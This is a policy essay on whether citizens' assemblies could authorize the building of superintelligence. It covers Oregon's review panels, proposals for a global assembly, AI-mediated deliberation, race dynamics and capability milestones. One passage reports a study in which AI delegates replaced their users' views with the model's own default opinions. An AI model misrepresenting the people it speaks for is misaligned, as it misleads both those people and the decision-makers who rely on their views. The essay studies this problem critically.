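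The missing wording is a serious problem because answers about AI vary so much with the question. One slide reports that 18% of Americans are optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society but that 44% are optimistic about its future development. The firm's aims are another reason for caution, since the slides end by comparing how well videos on different topics increase support for Democrats. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, dismisses the whole document as party messaging in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026). That seems too harsh on the data, since Blue Rose's finding that 57% thought AI was moving too fast is in line with other polls. But the criticism is a fair warning about which questions the firm chose to ask and publish.

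Even if the 66% figure is accurate, it shows support only for "helping to set" rules, which is an advisory role. Someone could support that and still be among the 39% who wouldn't trust a panel to decide for everyone. To measure support for authorization, pollsters would have to ask whether building superintelligence should stay illegal unless a panel of randomly chosen citizens votes to allow it. They should also ask whether respondents would accept a vote that went against them.

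### Carrying the panel's learning to voters

If the problem is that only the members learn about the issue, one remedy is to share what they learned with the public. Oregon has tried this more seriously than anywhere else, through its Citizens' Initiative Review, which sends statements to voters.

According to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review Commission*, Oregon law requires the panel to give each side equal time unless a majority of its members decides otherwise. The panel then writes its key findings and separate statements for and against the measure, each of no more than 250 words. If the panel is unanimous, the other side's space carries a note that no panelist took that position. Six of the 11 people who run the commission are former panelists.

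The 2010 panel on a ballot measure for longer prison sentences found consequences that even the measure's supporters hadn't fully considered. In an experiment, reading the panel's statement cut support from two-thirds to 40%, but the measure passed anyway. Gastil, whose book had proposed panels of this kind, reports that just over 40% of voters knew about the review, and that most of these said they had read the statement.

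A rough calculation suggests that too few voters read the statement for it to defeat the measure. If 30% of voters read it and it affected them as it did people in the experiment, statewide support would have fallen only to about 59%. More than 60% of voters would have had to read it for the measure to fail. A panel on superintelligence could likewise persuade most people who read its statement and still lose the referendum.

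In 2018 Már and Gastil tested the statements from three trial panels on local voters. Some read only the official pamphlet, while others read the panel's statement, with or without the pamphlet. The statements did not reveal how the panelists had voted.

| Measure | Panel's vote | Readers of the pamphlet only | Readers of the statement | Election result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing bond, Portland area | 12–8 against | 54% for, 27% against | 36% for, 49% against | Passed with 59% |
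| Rent control, California | 12–8 for | 28% for, 40% against | 33% for, 34% against | Failed with 41% |
| Hospital staffing, Massachusetts | 10–7 against | More against than for | No significant difference | Failed with 30% |

The Portland statement reversed the majority opinion among its readers. The California statement moved opinion towards the panel's view, but the change was just short of statistical significance. Readers who distrusted mini-publics responded to the statements about as much as those who trusted them. An assembly on superintelligence might therefore influence people who would not agree to be bound by it.

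It is less clear whether the statements passed on what the panels had learned. Már and Gastil also asked voters factual questions about the measures. In Massachusetts, people who had read only the pamphlet tended to get them wrong, and people who had also read the statement tended to get them right, but the two groups' votes hardly differed. In Portland and California, where voting intentions shifted, knowledge didn't measurably improve. The surveys may have been too small to detect an improvement, especially in Portland, where only 203 people responded. But some readers may simply have noticed which way the panel leaned and followed it.

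Gastil (2014), in *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues*, defends using a citizens' panel's judgment as a shortcut. On this argument, people who know little about a measure will rely on some cue, and the judgment of similar people who have studied it is a better cue than a party's endorsement. That is reasonable for a housing bond. But if a referendum on superintelligence is supposed to show that the public consented after understanding the risks, votes copied from the panel add much less evidence of that.

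In two of the elections in the table, voters went against the panel. Those panels were closely divided, so a different 20 people might have reached the opposite view. But the panel on prison sentences was nearly unanimous, and voters went against it too.

Money has been a persistent weakness. After the 2012 election, the Oregon Legislature recorded that the commission lived on gifts and grants, had no permanent staff and relied on a nonprofit to raise funds. Under Oregon Statutes' *Determination of sufficient funds for commission and citizen panels*, the commission has to work out before each general election whether it can afford to do its job. A later bill in the Oregon Legislature would have abolished it. In 2026 there was nothing for it to review, because no citizens' initiative qualified for the ballot for the first time since 1966, according to Nesbitt (2026), in *Are we letting Oregon’s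 initiative process become a playground for political weirdness?*

Oregon bars its Citizens' Initiative Review Commission from taking money from companies, unions and political action committees. A review of superintelligence would need the same rule and a guaranteed public budget, because people who had made their fortunes from AI would be among the donors best able to pay for mailing a statement to every voter.

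## One assembly for the whole world: proposals, trials and AI-assisted deliberation

Oregon's panels report to the voters who will live with the result. Most of the people who would live with the result of a national panel on superintelligence would be in other countries and could not be selected for it.

Plans for national panels can leave one country's citizens deciding for people elsewhere. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes a council of 100 Americans who would study AI for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from a pool supplied partly by the leading companies. People all over the world use American models, so the council would be choosing values for them too.

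### A hundred seats for eight billion people

The obvious remedy is to draw the members from everyone. The table divides 100 seats by population, using UN estimates for 2025.

| Place | Seats out of 100 |
|---|---|
| India | 17.8 |
| China | 17.2 |
| European Union | 5.5 |
| United States | 4.2 |
| Nigeria | 2.9 |
| Japan | 1.5 |
| United Kingdom | 0.8 |
| Taiwan | 0.3 |

Nineteen countries have enough people for a full seat, and the other 170 or so would share about 31 seats. Americans would have about four. About one purely random draw in 75 would include no Americans, though country quotas would prevent this. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, would have a member in about one assembly in four.

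This division is fair if what matters is who would be harmed, since a Nigerian has as much to lose as an American. It would be very hard to persuade the US Congress to let 96 foreigners and four Americans decide what American companies may build. If approval required 80 votes, the Chinese and American members together would have just about enough to block it, although people drawn by lot have no obligation to vote with their compatriots.

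A random sample of 100 people is as accurate for the world as for Canada, because the margin of error depends on sample size and hardly at all on population size. But a world sample of 100 would include only about four Americans, and four people reveal almost nothing about American opinion. For Britain to have 100 members, the assembly would need about 12,000 in total.

Audrey Tang argues that 1,000 randomly chosen people tend to reach the same conclusions as 10,000 or 100,000, and calls this "provably scale-free". That holds for the opinions people arrive with, but nobody has proved it for panels that deliberate, where one persuasive member can change the result. In an assembly with 100 seats, each person's chance of serving would be about 1 in 82 million. Tang points out that even an assembly of 10,000 would leave most of humanity uninvited, and so wants local meetings where anyone can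 contribute.

### What the proposals would let an assembly do

In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) proposed that the UN commission a global assembly on AI. It would agree on limits for the technology and write a universal bill of rights, and local assemblies would turn these into policies for their own countries. Former members of citizens' assemblies would help govern the process, with a balance between richer and poorer countries. Leaders in AI would also help design it, which would be a serious weakness if the assembly had to decide whether those leaders could go ahead. The bill of rights was meant to guide AI's "continued development", so stopping development doesn't seem to have been an option.

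In 2024 Connected by Data, a British nonprofit that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, set out five ways to organize a global deliberation:

- a panel that reviews the work of the international AI summits
- an independent global assembly
- a series of local dialogues around the world
- a large online process that uses technology to collect and sort opinions
- adding AI to the agenda of deliberations on other subjects

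Only the independent assembly resembles a body that could authorize anything. The others would mostly gather views for somebody else to use.

In August 2026, Landemore proposed a three-tier plan because she thinks a full in-person process may take too long. In the first tier, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people everywhere what they want AI to do and what it should never be allowed to do. This could produce a draft constitution within months, with separate results for regions that disagree. In the second tier, people would deliberate with one another online, helped by AI facilitators. The third tier would consist of national and local assemblies, with referendums where possible, followed by a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts.

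Landemore compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. She adds that countries or companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to chips. That would be a real penalty for most countries, but it would hardly threaten the United States, whose companies design most of the leading AI chips.

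One Project's plan for a Global AI Assembly, or GAIA, would give citizens the most power. Citizens' assemblies would set goals and red lines, and a technical body answering to them would turn these into binding standards. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Existing governments would do most of the enforcing, through chip controls, regulation, taxes, lawsuits and public shareholdings in AI companies.

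In September 2026, Landemore and Tang made a different case for an assembly, arguing that one independent of AI companies and governments would help rival powers trust each other enough to slow down.

| Proposal | Who would convene it | Force of its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Landemore and colleagues, 2023 | The UN | Not specified |
| Landemore's three tiers, 2026 | AI companies at first, then the UN | Moral and diplomatic |
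| Landemore and Tang, 2026 | A body independent of companies and governments | Depends on rivals believing it |
| One Project's GAIA | A new international institution | Binding, if governments enforce it |

None of these plans would prohibit anyone from building superintelligence without the assembly's approval. GAIA comes closest, because its assemblies could adopt such a ban as their first red line. Governments would still have to enact the ban and give up the right to lift it themselves.

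### What the trials achieved

The Danish Board of Technology organized the first large trial, World Wide Views on Global Warming, on 26 September 2009. About 4,000 people took part in 38 countries. National organizers each recruited roughly 100 people to reflect their country's population. Everyone read the same booklet, watched the same videos, discussed the issues in their own language and voted on the same multiple-choice questions. About nine in ten thought it was urgent to reach a climate agreement at the Copenhagen summit that December, which ended without a binding treaty. In June 2015, before the Paris climate summit, the Board and its partners repeated the exercise with about 10,000 people in 76 countries.

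This format largely avoids the language problem, and it would suit a yes-or-no question. But participants never meet anyone from another country, so Americans could vote to accept a risk for the whole world without hearing from any Nigerians.

The Global Assembly of 2021 brought people from different countries together online. Its organizers used a lottery weighted by population density to pick 100 places around the world. Local organizations recruited candidates near each place, and a second lottery with quotas chose the 100 members of the core assembly. The local organizations also helped members with internet access and translation. The members spent 68 hours considering how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively. They presented a declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow. No government was obliged to respond to it, and it had little visible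 effect on the negotiations.

Speakers had to pause for translators, which used up much of the discussion time, and the translators couldn't always convey nuance or personal stories. The organizers lacked the capacity to translate some of the learning materials. English was the common language, so English speakers had easier access to information. An evaluation led by the political scientist Nicole Curato also suggested that the framing may have favored better-off people by focusing more on preventing climate change than on coping with it. A briefing on superintelligence written in English could similarly focus on extinction and include little about, for example, what happens to a country whose economy depends on call centers.

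Interpreting is also expensive. Real-time interpreters normally work in pairs, so an assembly of 100 people who spoke 30 languages would need about 60 interpreters, and more once members split into small groups. Holding a separate citizens' assembly in each of the UN's 193 member states instead would cost about €350 million, at the OECD's average of €1.8 million each, and many of those governments wouldn't let theirs deliberate freely.

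The European Union has the most experience of running multilingual panels. The Conference on the Future of Europe, in 2021 and 2022, included four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens, with interpretation for all 24 official languages. Landemore and colleagues report that the conference's website had 5 million visitors and its events 700,000 participants. Every member state had at least one woman and one man on each panel, so small countries got more than their proportional share. A world assembly with 100 seats couldn't do this, because two members for each of 193 countries would require 386 seats.

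The conference ended with 49 proposals, some of which required changing the EU's treaties. The European Parliament asked for a convention to consider treaty changes, but a year later national governments hadn't agreed to hold one. The European Commission has had more success with later panels on subjects within its own powers. In 2023, about 140 people spent three weekends discussing virtual worlds and made 23 recommendations, which the Commission drew on for a strategy it published that July. The Commission wanted the advice and had the authority to act on it, but no institution has comparable authority over AI worldwide.

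The Global Citizens' Assembly is the successor to the 2021 trial. One Project describes a model in which community assemblies feed into a central assembly connected to international institutions, and says the organizers were expanding it for the 2025 climate summit in Brazil.

The Global Citizens' Assembly also supports the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring public deliberation into international AI governance. Other supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, and Connected by Data is the campaign's interim secretariat. In July 2026 the campaign published a white paper and sent the UN recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all 193 member states. By September it was holding workshops on a toolkit for community assemblies.

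The white paper's summary, in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, proposes that governments create "docking points", places in official meetings where leaders would have to hear and consider citizens' conclusions. It suggests the UN dialogue and the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. A docking point would give citizens less power than East Belgium's law does, because leaders wouldn't have to reply to each recommendation. It could still be useful, since nobody was obliged to listen to the Global Assembly.

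### Using AI to find common ground

It is hard for a democratic process to involve a great many people, treat them as equals and have them deliberate seriously all at once, a problem Fishkin has described as a trilemma. A referendum lacks deliberation, and a citizens' assembly leaves out almost everyone. Researchers hope that AI could let far larger groups deliberate.

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is the best-known attempt. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

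1. Each member of a small group writes a short text giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts a set of statements, perhaps 32, that try to express what the group has in common.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and returns the winner, or the few best drafts, to the group.
5. Members vote and write criticisms, the models produce revised statements, and the members vote again.

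The vote count uses the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time. A draft wins if a majority prefers it to each of the others. If no draft meets that test, the method uses chains of pairwise victories to identify the strongest draft. Tessler and colleagues report that this simulated election contributed more to the system's success than the drafting did.

The original experiments, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), involved 5,734 participants. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, by a modest majority of just over 56% according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), and rated them as clearer and less biased. The machine also took seconds, while human mediators took several minutes. Groups were less divided after the process. The machine's first drafts weighted majority and minority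 opinions in proportion to their numbers, and its revised drafts gave minorities somewhat more weight.

A method that searches for agreement may be poorly suited to deciding whether to permit something. Suppose 40 people want to allow superintelligence now, 45 never want it, and 15 would allow it once it is safe. Everyone in the first two groups ranks "once it is safe" second. That statement then beats "now" by 60 to 40 and "never" by 55 to 45, so it wins even though only 15 people rank it first. It fairly describes what the group could accept, but it leaves open what counts as safe, which is most of what the group disagrees about. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites a related objection from Volpe, who argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, since Habermas didn't think discussion should be organized to produce consensus.

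The experiments also used small groups and took about 15 minutes per question. Nobody has yet shown that the machine could fairly summarize what a million people think. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, a 2026 review of ways to enlarge deliberation with AI, treats people's willingness to take part as a separate problem. This is right, because people who distrust AI may not want it to mediate a debate about whether to build more of it. In a German survey experiment, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it.

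Taiwan gave AI a smaller role in a 2024 assembly on fraudulent online ads that used faked images of real people. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and chose 447 people to match the population. According to Tang, they met online in rooms of ten, where AI only facilitated, and a member had to persuade the rest of the room before a proposal could advance. A Taiwanese language model then combined the proposals from the 44 rooms into one package. Tang reports that 85% of the members agreed with it, that the others could live with it, and that impersonation ads fell by 94% within a year.

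That is probably the best case so far of AI helping a large panel influence policy, but the subject was easy, since hardly anyone defends scam ads. The country also had one main language and a government that wanted the answer, so it faced few of the difficulties a world assembly would.

### AI delegates for people who are absent

Even with an AI mediator, people have to read, write and come back later, so some researchers have tried having AI agents deliberate in their place. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, studied a public website where an agent interviews its user, writes down what it learns, and then joins debates without asking the user again. The agents write and rank statements, and the Schulze method picks a winner. Users can correct anything their agent has written. The site had 159 agents and 140 debates at the time of the study.

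The agents' opinions were very alike. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, opinions that agents wrote by themselves averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions based on an interview about the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably with a wider range of models, were just as similar. Low and colleagues suggest that a model's default position on a subject may be replacing its information about the user. However, only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, and similarity is an imperfect test of accuracy.

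Users rarely noticed or cared. Only eight of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents ever revised one. If a billion people had delegates like these, an assembly could announce that humanity had approved superintelligence when it had mostly recorded the opinions of a few language models. A random sample at least consists of people who have thought about the question. Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels similarly criticize AI simulations of citizens in an essay series from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy.

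Delegates might be more useful for preparing a human assembly, by finding arguments that the organizers had missed. The assembly's members could then decide which arguments deserved an answer.

### When AI companies run the consultation

Landemore would start with the AI companies because nobody else can reach so many people. By June 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion monthly users, and Google's and Meta's assistants had about as many. She acknowledges that the result would have limited legitimacy, but notes that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected this. But a mistaken decision to build superintelligence might leave no later generations to correct it.

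Asking a chatbot's users would also miss many of the people most likely to object. Suppose one person in eight uses the chatbot, and 20% of users and 50% of everyone else oppose superintelligence. About 46% of the population is then opposed, but a consultation of users would measure opposition at 20%, even if millions replied.

The models add another bias. Landemore cites The Economist's comparison of 25 leading models with a survey of values in 88 countries. Some models were more secular or more individualist than any society in the survey, and the models tended to narrow the range of the world's moral views. If they summarized humanity's answers, they might understate the views of religious or traditional societies. Landemore suggests having several models debate each other and record their disagreements, but notes that a few companies would still control them all.

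AI translation is cheap and works in real time, so it could solve much of the interpreting problem. But it is worse for languages with little written text to train on, so speakers of those languages would get a poorer version of the debate.

The companies also have a stake in the answer. When Sam Altman recently explained how OpenAI's approach to strict safety guardrails differs from Anthropic's, he said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice and argues that AI governance must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. A consultation that OpenAI ran on its own product would probably not meet any of these standards, because the company would choose the wording, the users who saw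 the question and the model that read the replies.

An honest company could reduce its conflict of interest by lending its technology and giving up control of the process. An independent body would write the questions and draw a random sample that included people who don't use chatbots. Several companies' models would summarize the same answers, and human readers would check the summaries against a few thousand randomly chosen answers. The companies would then do little more than a telephone network does for a pollster. That seems acceptable for gathering opinions before an assembly meets, but a company shouldn't run any part of the vote on its own application.

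### The race as a stag hunt

An assembly could also help governments out of a race that neither side wants. The usual argument against slowing down is that if either the United States or China does, the other will win. Landemore and Tang think this is closer to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, as people often describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Rousseau's hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, and go after a hare only when they stop trusting the others.

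Some invented numbers show the difference. The table gives the value of each outcome to one country.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We slow down | 4 | 0 |
| We race | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival slows down, then slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing down is better when *p* is more than two-thirds, so the country doesn't need to be forced if it is fairly confident that its rival will slow down too.

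Inspection helps with this even if it doesn't change the rival's behavior. Suppose inspectors would detect cheating early enough for the country to catch up, so that being cheated is worth 1.5 instead of 0. Slowing down is then the better choice when *p* is above one-third.

All of this depends on the 3 in the bottom row being smaller than the 4 above it. If a government thinks that winning alone is worth 5, it will race even if it is sure that its rival has stopped. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Hendrix reports, and his administration has rejected calls for a slowdown, so it seems to value winning above a shared slowdown.

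Whether a government would race therefore depends on how dangerous it believes the race to be. Suppose winning safely is worth 10, catastrophe is worth −100, and a shared slowdown, worth 4, would avoid the danger. If *d* is the chance of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 10 − 110*d*, which is less than 4 when *d* is above about 5.5%. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a government that believed the median would still race and one that believed the mean would not. Landemore and Tang may well be right that a shared slowdown is better for everyone, but the situation is a stag hunt only if the governments believe it too.

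### What an assembly adds to inspection

Landemore and Tang say that assurance needs verification and a witness all sides find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators see their systems much as employees do. But if the companies hire the evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, a rival company has little reason to feel reassured, and a rival government has even less.

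An assembly could help by choosing the evaluators or setting the thresholds. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a role of this kind, in which members set limits in advance so that officials can act quickly within them, then review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Both tasks suit people who deliberate slowly and have no technical training. Inspectors would have to catch hidden training runs, because an assembly is poorly suited to that work.

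Rival governments may not need a neutral witness. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's sites, and each trusted its own inspectors. American officials might also doubt the independence of 17 Chinese members whose government could punish them or their families. A secret ballot would hide their votes but not what they said in the discussions.

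An assembly's main contribution would probably be political. If a sample of humanity had asked for a pause, a president who ended it would have to explain the decision to voters, many of whom already want AI to slow down. In the first table, a one-point penalty for racing would lower the confidence a country needs in its rival from two-thirds to one-third, as much as the inspections did. The penalty would be smaller in China, where the government doesn't face competitive elections and controls most of what people would hear about the assembly.

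It might be small elsewhere too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers pay too much attention to sortition and deliberation and too little to the enduring publics that shape collective behavior. The world has hardly any such public. There is no newspaper, party or union that reaches most of humanity and could remind a government a year later what the assembly decided.

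### If one power ignores the verdict

Suppose a world assembly refuses permission and the United States goes ahead anyway. In the stag hunt, countries that obey the verdict then get the worst outcome, so China would have good reason to resume too. Governments would probably insist on a clause that released them from the ban if another power broke it. Such a clause is reasonable for each government, but it would let one country end the ban for everyone.

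One Project answers that GAIA wouldn't need China, because a few democratic states control the supply of advanced chips and could enforce its rules together. It compares this to the IAEA, which didn't need the Soviet Union to agree on every point. But the Soviet Union was a founding member of the IAEA, and the agency depends on governments letting its inspectors in. North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon four years later. Chip controls are also far more useful against China than against the United States, the country that has most openly rejected a slowdown. The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan could in principle refuse to supply American companies with chips or chipmaking machines, but all three have close security ties to Washington.

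AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the common objection that coordinating with the whole world seems "wildly tricky". A ban on superintelligence, however, might need agreement from only the few countries able to build it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* tentatively proposes regulation, in the United States alone, to control when companies develop AI above a given level of ability. A national law of this kind could be in force before a world assembly was ready to deliberate.

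A national law could also give the rest of the world a say. Congress could forbid building superintelligence unless both an American panel and a world assembly approved it, much as Chicago's billboard law required the neighbors' consent. American courts could then enforce the world assembly's refusal, which they could not do for any international body without such a law. Congress would be very unlikely to pass this law while China had nothing similar. It might consider one that took effect only when China adopted matching rules and let inspectors check that it was following them.

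## Renewing or withdrawing permission as AI capabilities grow

A national or worldwide panel on superintelligence would be voting on something nobody had built, whereas the Shin-Gori panel was judging nuclear reactors, which South Korea had run for decades. The superintelligence panel would have only forecasts and the developer's plans, and training might produce abilities that neither covered.

Members' knowledge of the developer could also go out of date. In late 2026 Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model, the first stage of building it, from November to January at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay let the company move staff to security work, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Many of these may have been trivial, but a panel that had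 approved the model in October, partly because it trusted the company's security, would not have known about them.

Permission to build superintelligence might be impossible to take back once the system exists. Granting it in stages would keep the choice open for longer. Each approval would let developers build up to the next capability milestone, and going further without a new approval would be illegal.

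The body could also withdraw its permission between milestones. In 2026 Anthropic proposed a testing regime, modeled on American aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed. Under a plan OpenAI had published eight days earlier, the evaluator couldn't block deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Reversing a deployment is practical while a model runs only in its developer's data centers, but it is much less useful after somebody has stolen a copy.

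### Who would sit on a standing body

Repeated votes require a permanent body whose members are replaced by lot at intervals. Yale students have drafted a constitution for one, the Artificial Intelligence Regulation Authority (AIRA). Its assembly would have 1,170 members, six from each of 195 countries. They would meet in person for two weeks, seven hours a day, and pass rules by a two-thirds vote. A completely new group would then replace them. A separate committee of 25, confirmed by the assembly, would enforce the rules against companies that had accepted AIRA's jurisdiction.

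The students chose full replacement so that more people could take part and fewer would drop out from being away from home too long. They acknowledge that each group might seem to be starting over, but say the experts would provide continuity. Rotation would make the members harder to capture, but companies would nominate some of the experts providing that continuity, alongside universities and research institutions. After five sessions, an expert could have discussed AI with 5,850 members, nearly all of whom were hearing the arguments for the first time.

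*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, by Antoine Vergne, proposes standing assemblies to oversee AI. Parallel juries would deal with safety, the economy, rights and shared global problems, and a "meta-jury" would settle conflicts between them. A public ledger would record every hearing, vote and expert briefing. The ledger is a good way to preserve knowledge without keeping the same members, although someone would still have to help new members use it.

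Neither plan ties its votes to AI capabilities. AIRA's assembly would meet at irregular intervals, depending on public demand and its own agenda. The plans also lack a process for developers to apply for permission, so both parts of the design have to be invented.

One compromise on rotation is to replace a third of the members every six months. Each person would serve for 18 months, and at least two-thirds would always have six months' experience. But if two votes came six months apart, two-thirds of the people voting the second time would have taken part in the first decision and might want to defend it. Companies would also have 18 months to get to know each member.

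It would probably be better for one body to build up knowledge and another to vote, much as East Belgium separates its permanent council from its assemblies. A council of perhaps 30 people, drawn by lot and replaced a third at a time, would follow the companies' work, maintain the ledger and help new panels find witnesses, but it would never vote on permission. For each milestone, organizers would draw a fresh panel of 100, which would vote once and then disband. The council could still slant what the panels heard, so opposing teams should write the briefings, and council members should be barred from working for AI companies for some years after they leave.

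### Choosing the milestones

AI companies already use capability thresholds in their own safety rules. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had crossed a threshold only after adding stronger safeguards and testing whether the model needed more. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary of the 2024 version, lists two abilities that called for stronger safeguards: helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and carrying out AI research autonomously.

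The US government has its own threshold, the "covered frontier model". The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs officials to test how well AI models can carry out cyber operations and to decide when a model meets that threshold. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks two further levels, which *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) explains. One is AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates their work, and the other is AI that can do nearly all white-collar jobs.

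Nobody has combined these levels into one sequence, but they could form a ladder.

| Possible milestone | Where the idea comes from | What a panel would mainly be judging |
|---|---|---|
| Serious help with weapons of mass destruction | Anthropic | Misuse by terrorists or states |
| Advanced cyber capabilities | The White House | Misuse, and the security of essential services |
| Full automation of AI research | Anthropic and Lifland | Whether people could still control what came next |
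| Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland | Jobs, and who would hold power |
| Superintelligence | The Future of Life Institute's Statement | All of these, including extinction |

A vote on cyber capabilities would come late, since the June order already directs officials to help rural hospitals and community banks get access to covered frontier models where appropriate. The vote might still be worth holding, because it would give the body practice while its mistakes would still be survivable.

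Capability thresholds are difficult to define precisely. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it admitted that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. The company also revises its rules often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed on July 8. An average citizens' assembly that first met on February 24 would have been less than halfway through its work by July 8.

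A developer has good reason to revise its milestones often as it learns, but it shouldn't be able to move a milestone it is close to reaching. The law could define each milestone in words and let a regulator update the tests for it. The standing council would have to agree to any change that made a milestone harder to trigger.

Milestones also have to come well before the danger. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares waiting until a model is nearly too dangerous to deploy with driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than you thought. A company can also create danger without deploying anything, for example by discovering methods that somebody then steals. A panel should therefore vote on automated AI research before a company builds a system capable of it, although the panel will then have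 to judge the system from forecasts.

### Who declares a milestone, and on what evidence

A developer that had to stop at a milestone would have an incentive to overlook it. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, which leaves the judgment to Anthropic. The June order gives the decision on covered frontier models to the director of the National Security Agency, who relies on classified tests. Secrecy is reasonable for tests of hacking ability, but the public couldn't check why a model had fallen just below the threshold.

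A safer rule would let the company, the regulator or independent evaluators inside the company declare a milestone, and would require building to stop as soon as any of them did. There would be some false alarms, but the regulator could resolve these with a few weeks of further tests, whereas the damage from a missed milestone might be permanent. The council could also call a vote if a year passed without a declaration.

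Companies use new models internally before they release them, so a model could reach a milestone months before anyone outside the company knew. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. A model can therefore speed up work on its successor without being released to customers. The window in the June order opens before a company shares a model with outside partners, which may be too late to catch this internal speedup.

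Amodei's plan would require companies to assess risks earlier, each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally. It would also give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The evaluators might still miss a project that a company hid. Employees who reported such a project would need legal protection, and probably a reward large enough to make up for the shares they might lose.

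Once somebody declared a milestone, the company would have to give the panel evidence. Anthropic's current policy provides for risk reports and outside review of them, which is a reasonable starting point if the regulator chooses the reviewers. Westover doubts the whole approach, arguing that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would then have to rely on contestable judgments under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and companies could continue dangerous work with official approval.

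If that is right, a careful panel would refuse at the first dangerous milestone, at least for now. But lay members might not recognize a weak safety report. To help them, the rules could require each application to include published predictions of what the next system would be able to do, how it would behave in tests and what might go wrong. The next panel could compare these predictions with what had happened, and members wouldn't need technical training to see that a developer had been wrong three times out of four.

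### Can an assembly keep up?

Vergne thinks sortition can match the pace of AI because panels can reconvene quickly, and cites the French climate convention as proof that ordinary people can deliberate fast. But the convention's seven weekends were spread over many months, much longer than the windows now under discussion for AI.

| Window or process | Length | What happens during it |
|---|---|---|
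| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days | The company doesn't use a new model to improve later ones |
| AIRA session | 14 days | Members learn, deliberate and vote |
| June 2026 order | Up to 30 days | The government has voluntary access to a model |
| Shin-Gori panel | 33 days | Members study, meet and vote |
| Waiting period in Amodei's plan | 60 to 90 days at first | As at Anthropic, but for every frontier company |
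| Average citizens' assembly | 47 weeks | Members meet, mostly at weekends, and vote |

Most of those 47 weeks are gaps between meetings. The average assembly meets for just under 19 days, which members could fit into six weeks at about three days a week if the state paid them and protected their jobs. Before that, the company might need two weeks to hand over its evidence, and examiners and the opposing teams another four to test the system and write the briefings. The vote and written reasons would take a final week. The whole process would therefore take 13 weeks, or 91 days, which is three times the window in the June order and a day longer than the top of Amodei's range. An agency could lengthen Amodei's period, so a panel might barely fit within it.

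The waiting period would keep a new model from working on its successors, but the company's staff and older models would carry on building them. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every model improvement from January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. By contrast, postponing one pre-training run by six weeks while research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. If they are even roughly right, pausing only the training run while a panel met would achieve very little, so the stop should also cover research on more capable systems.

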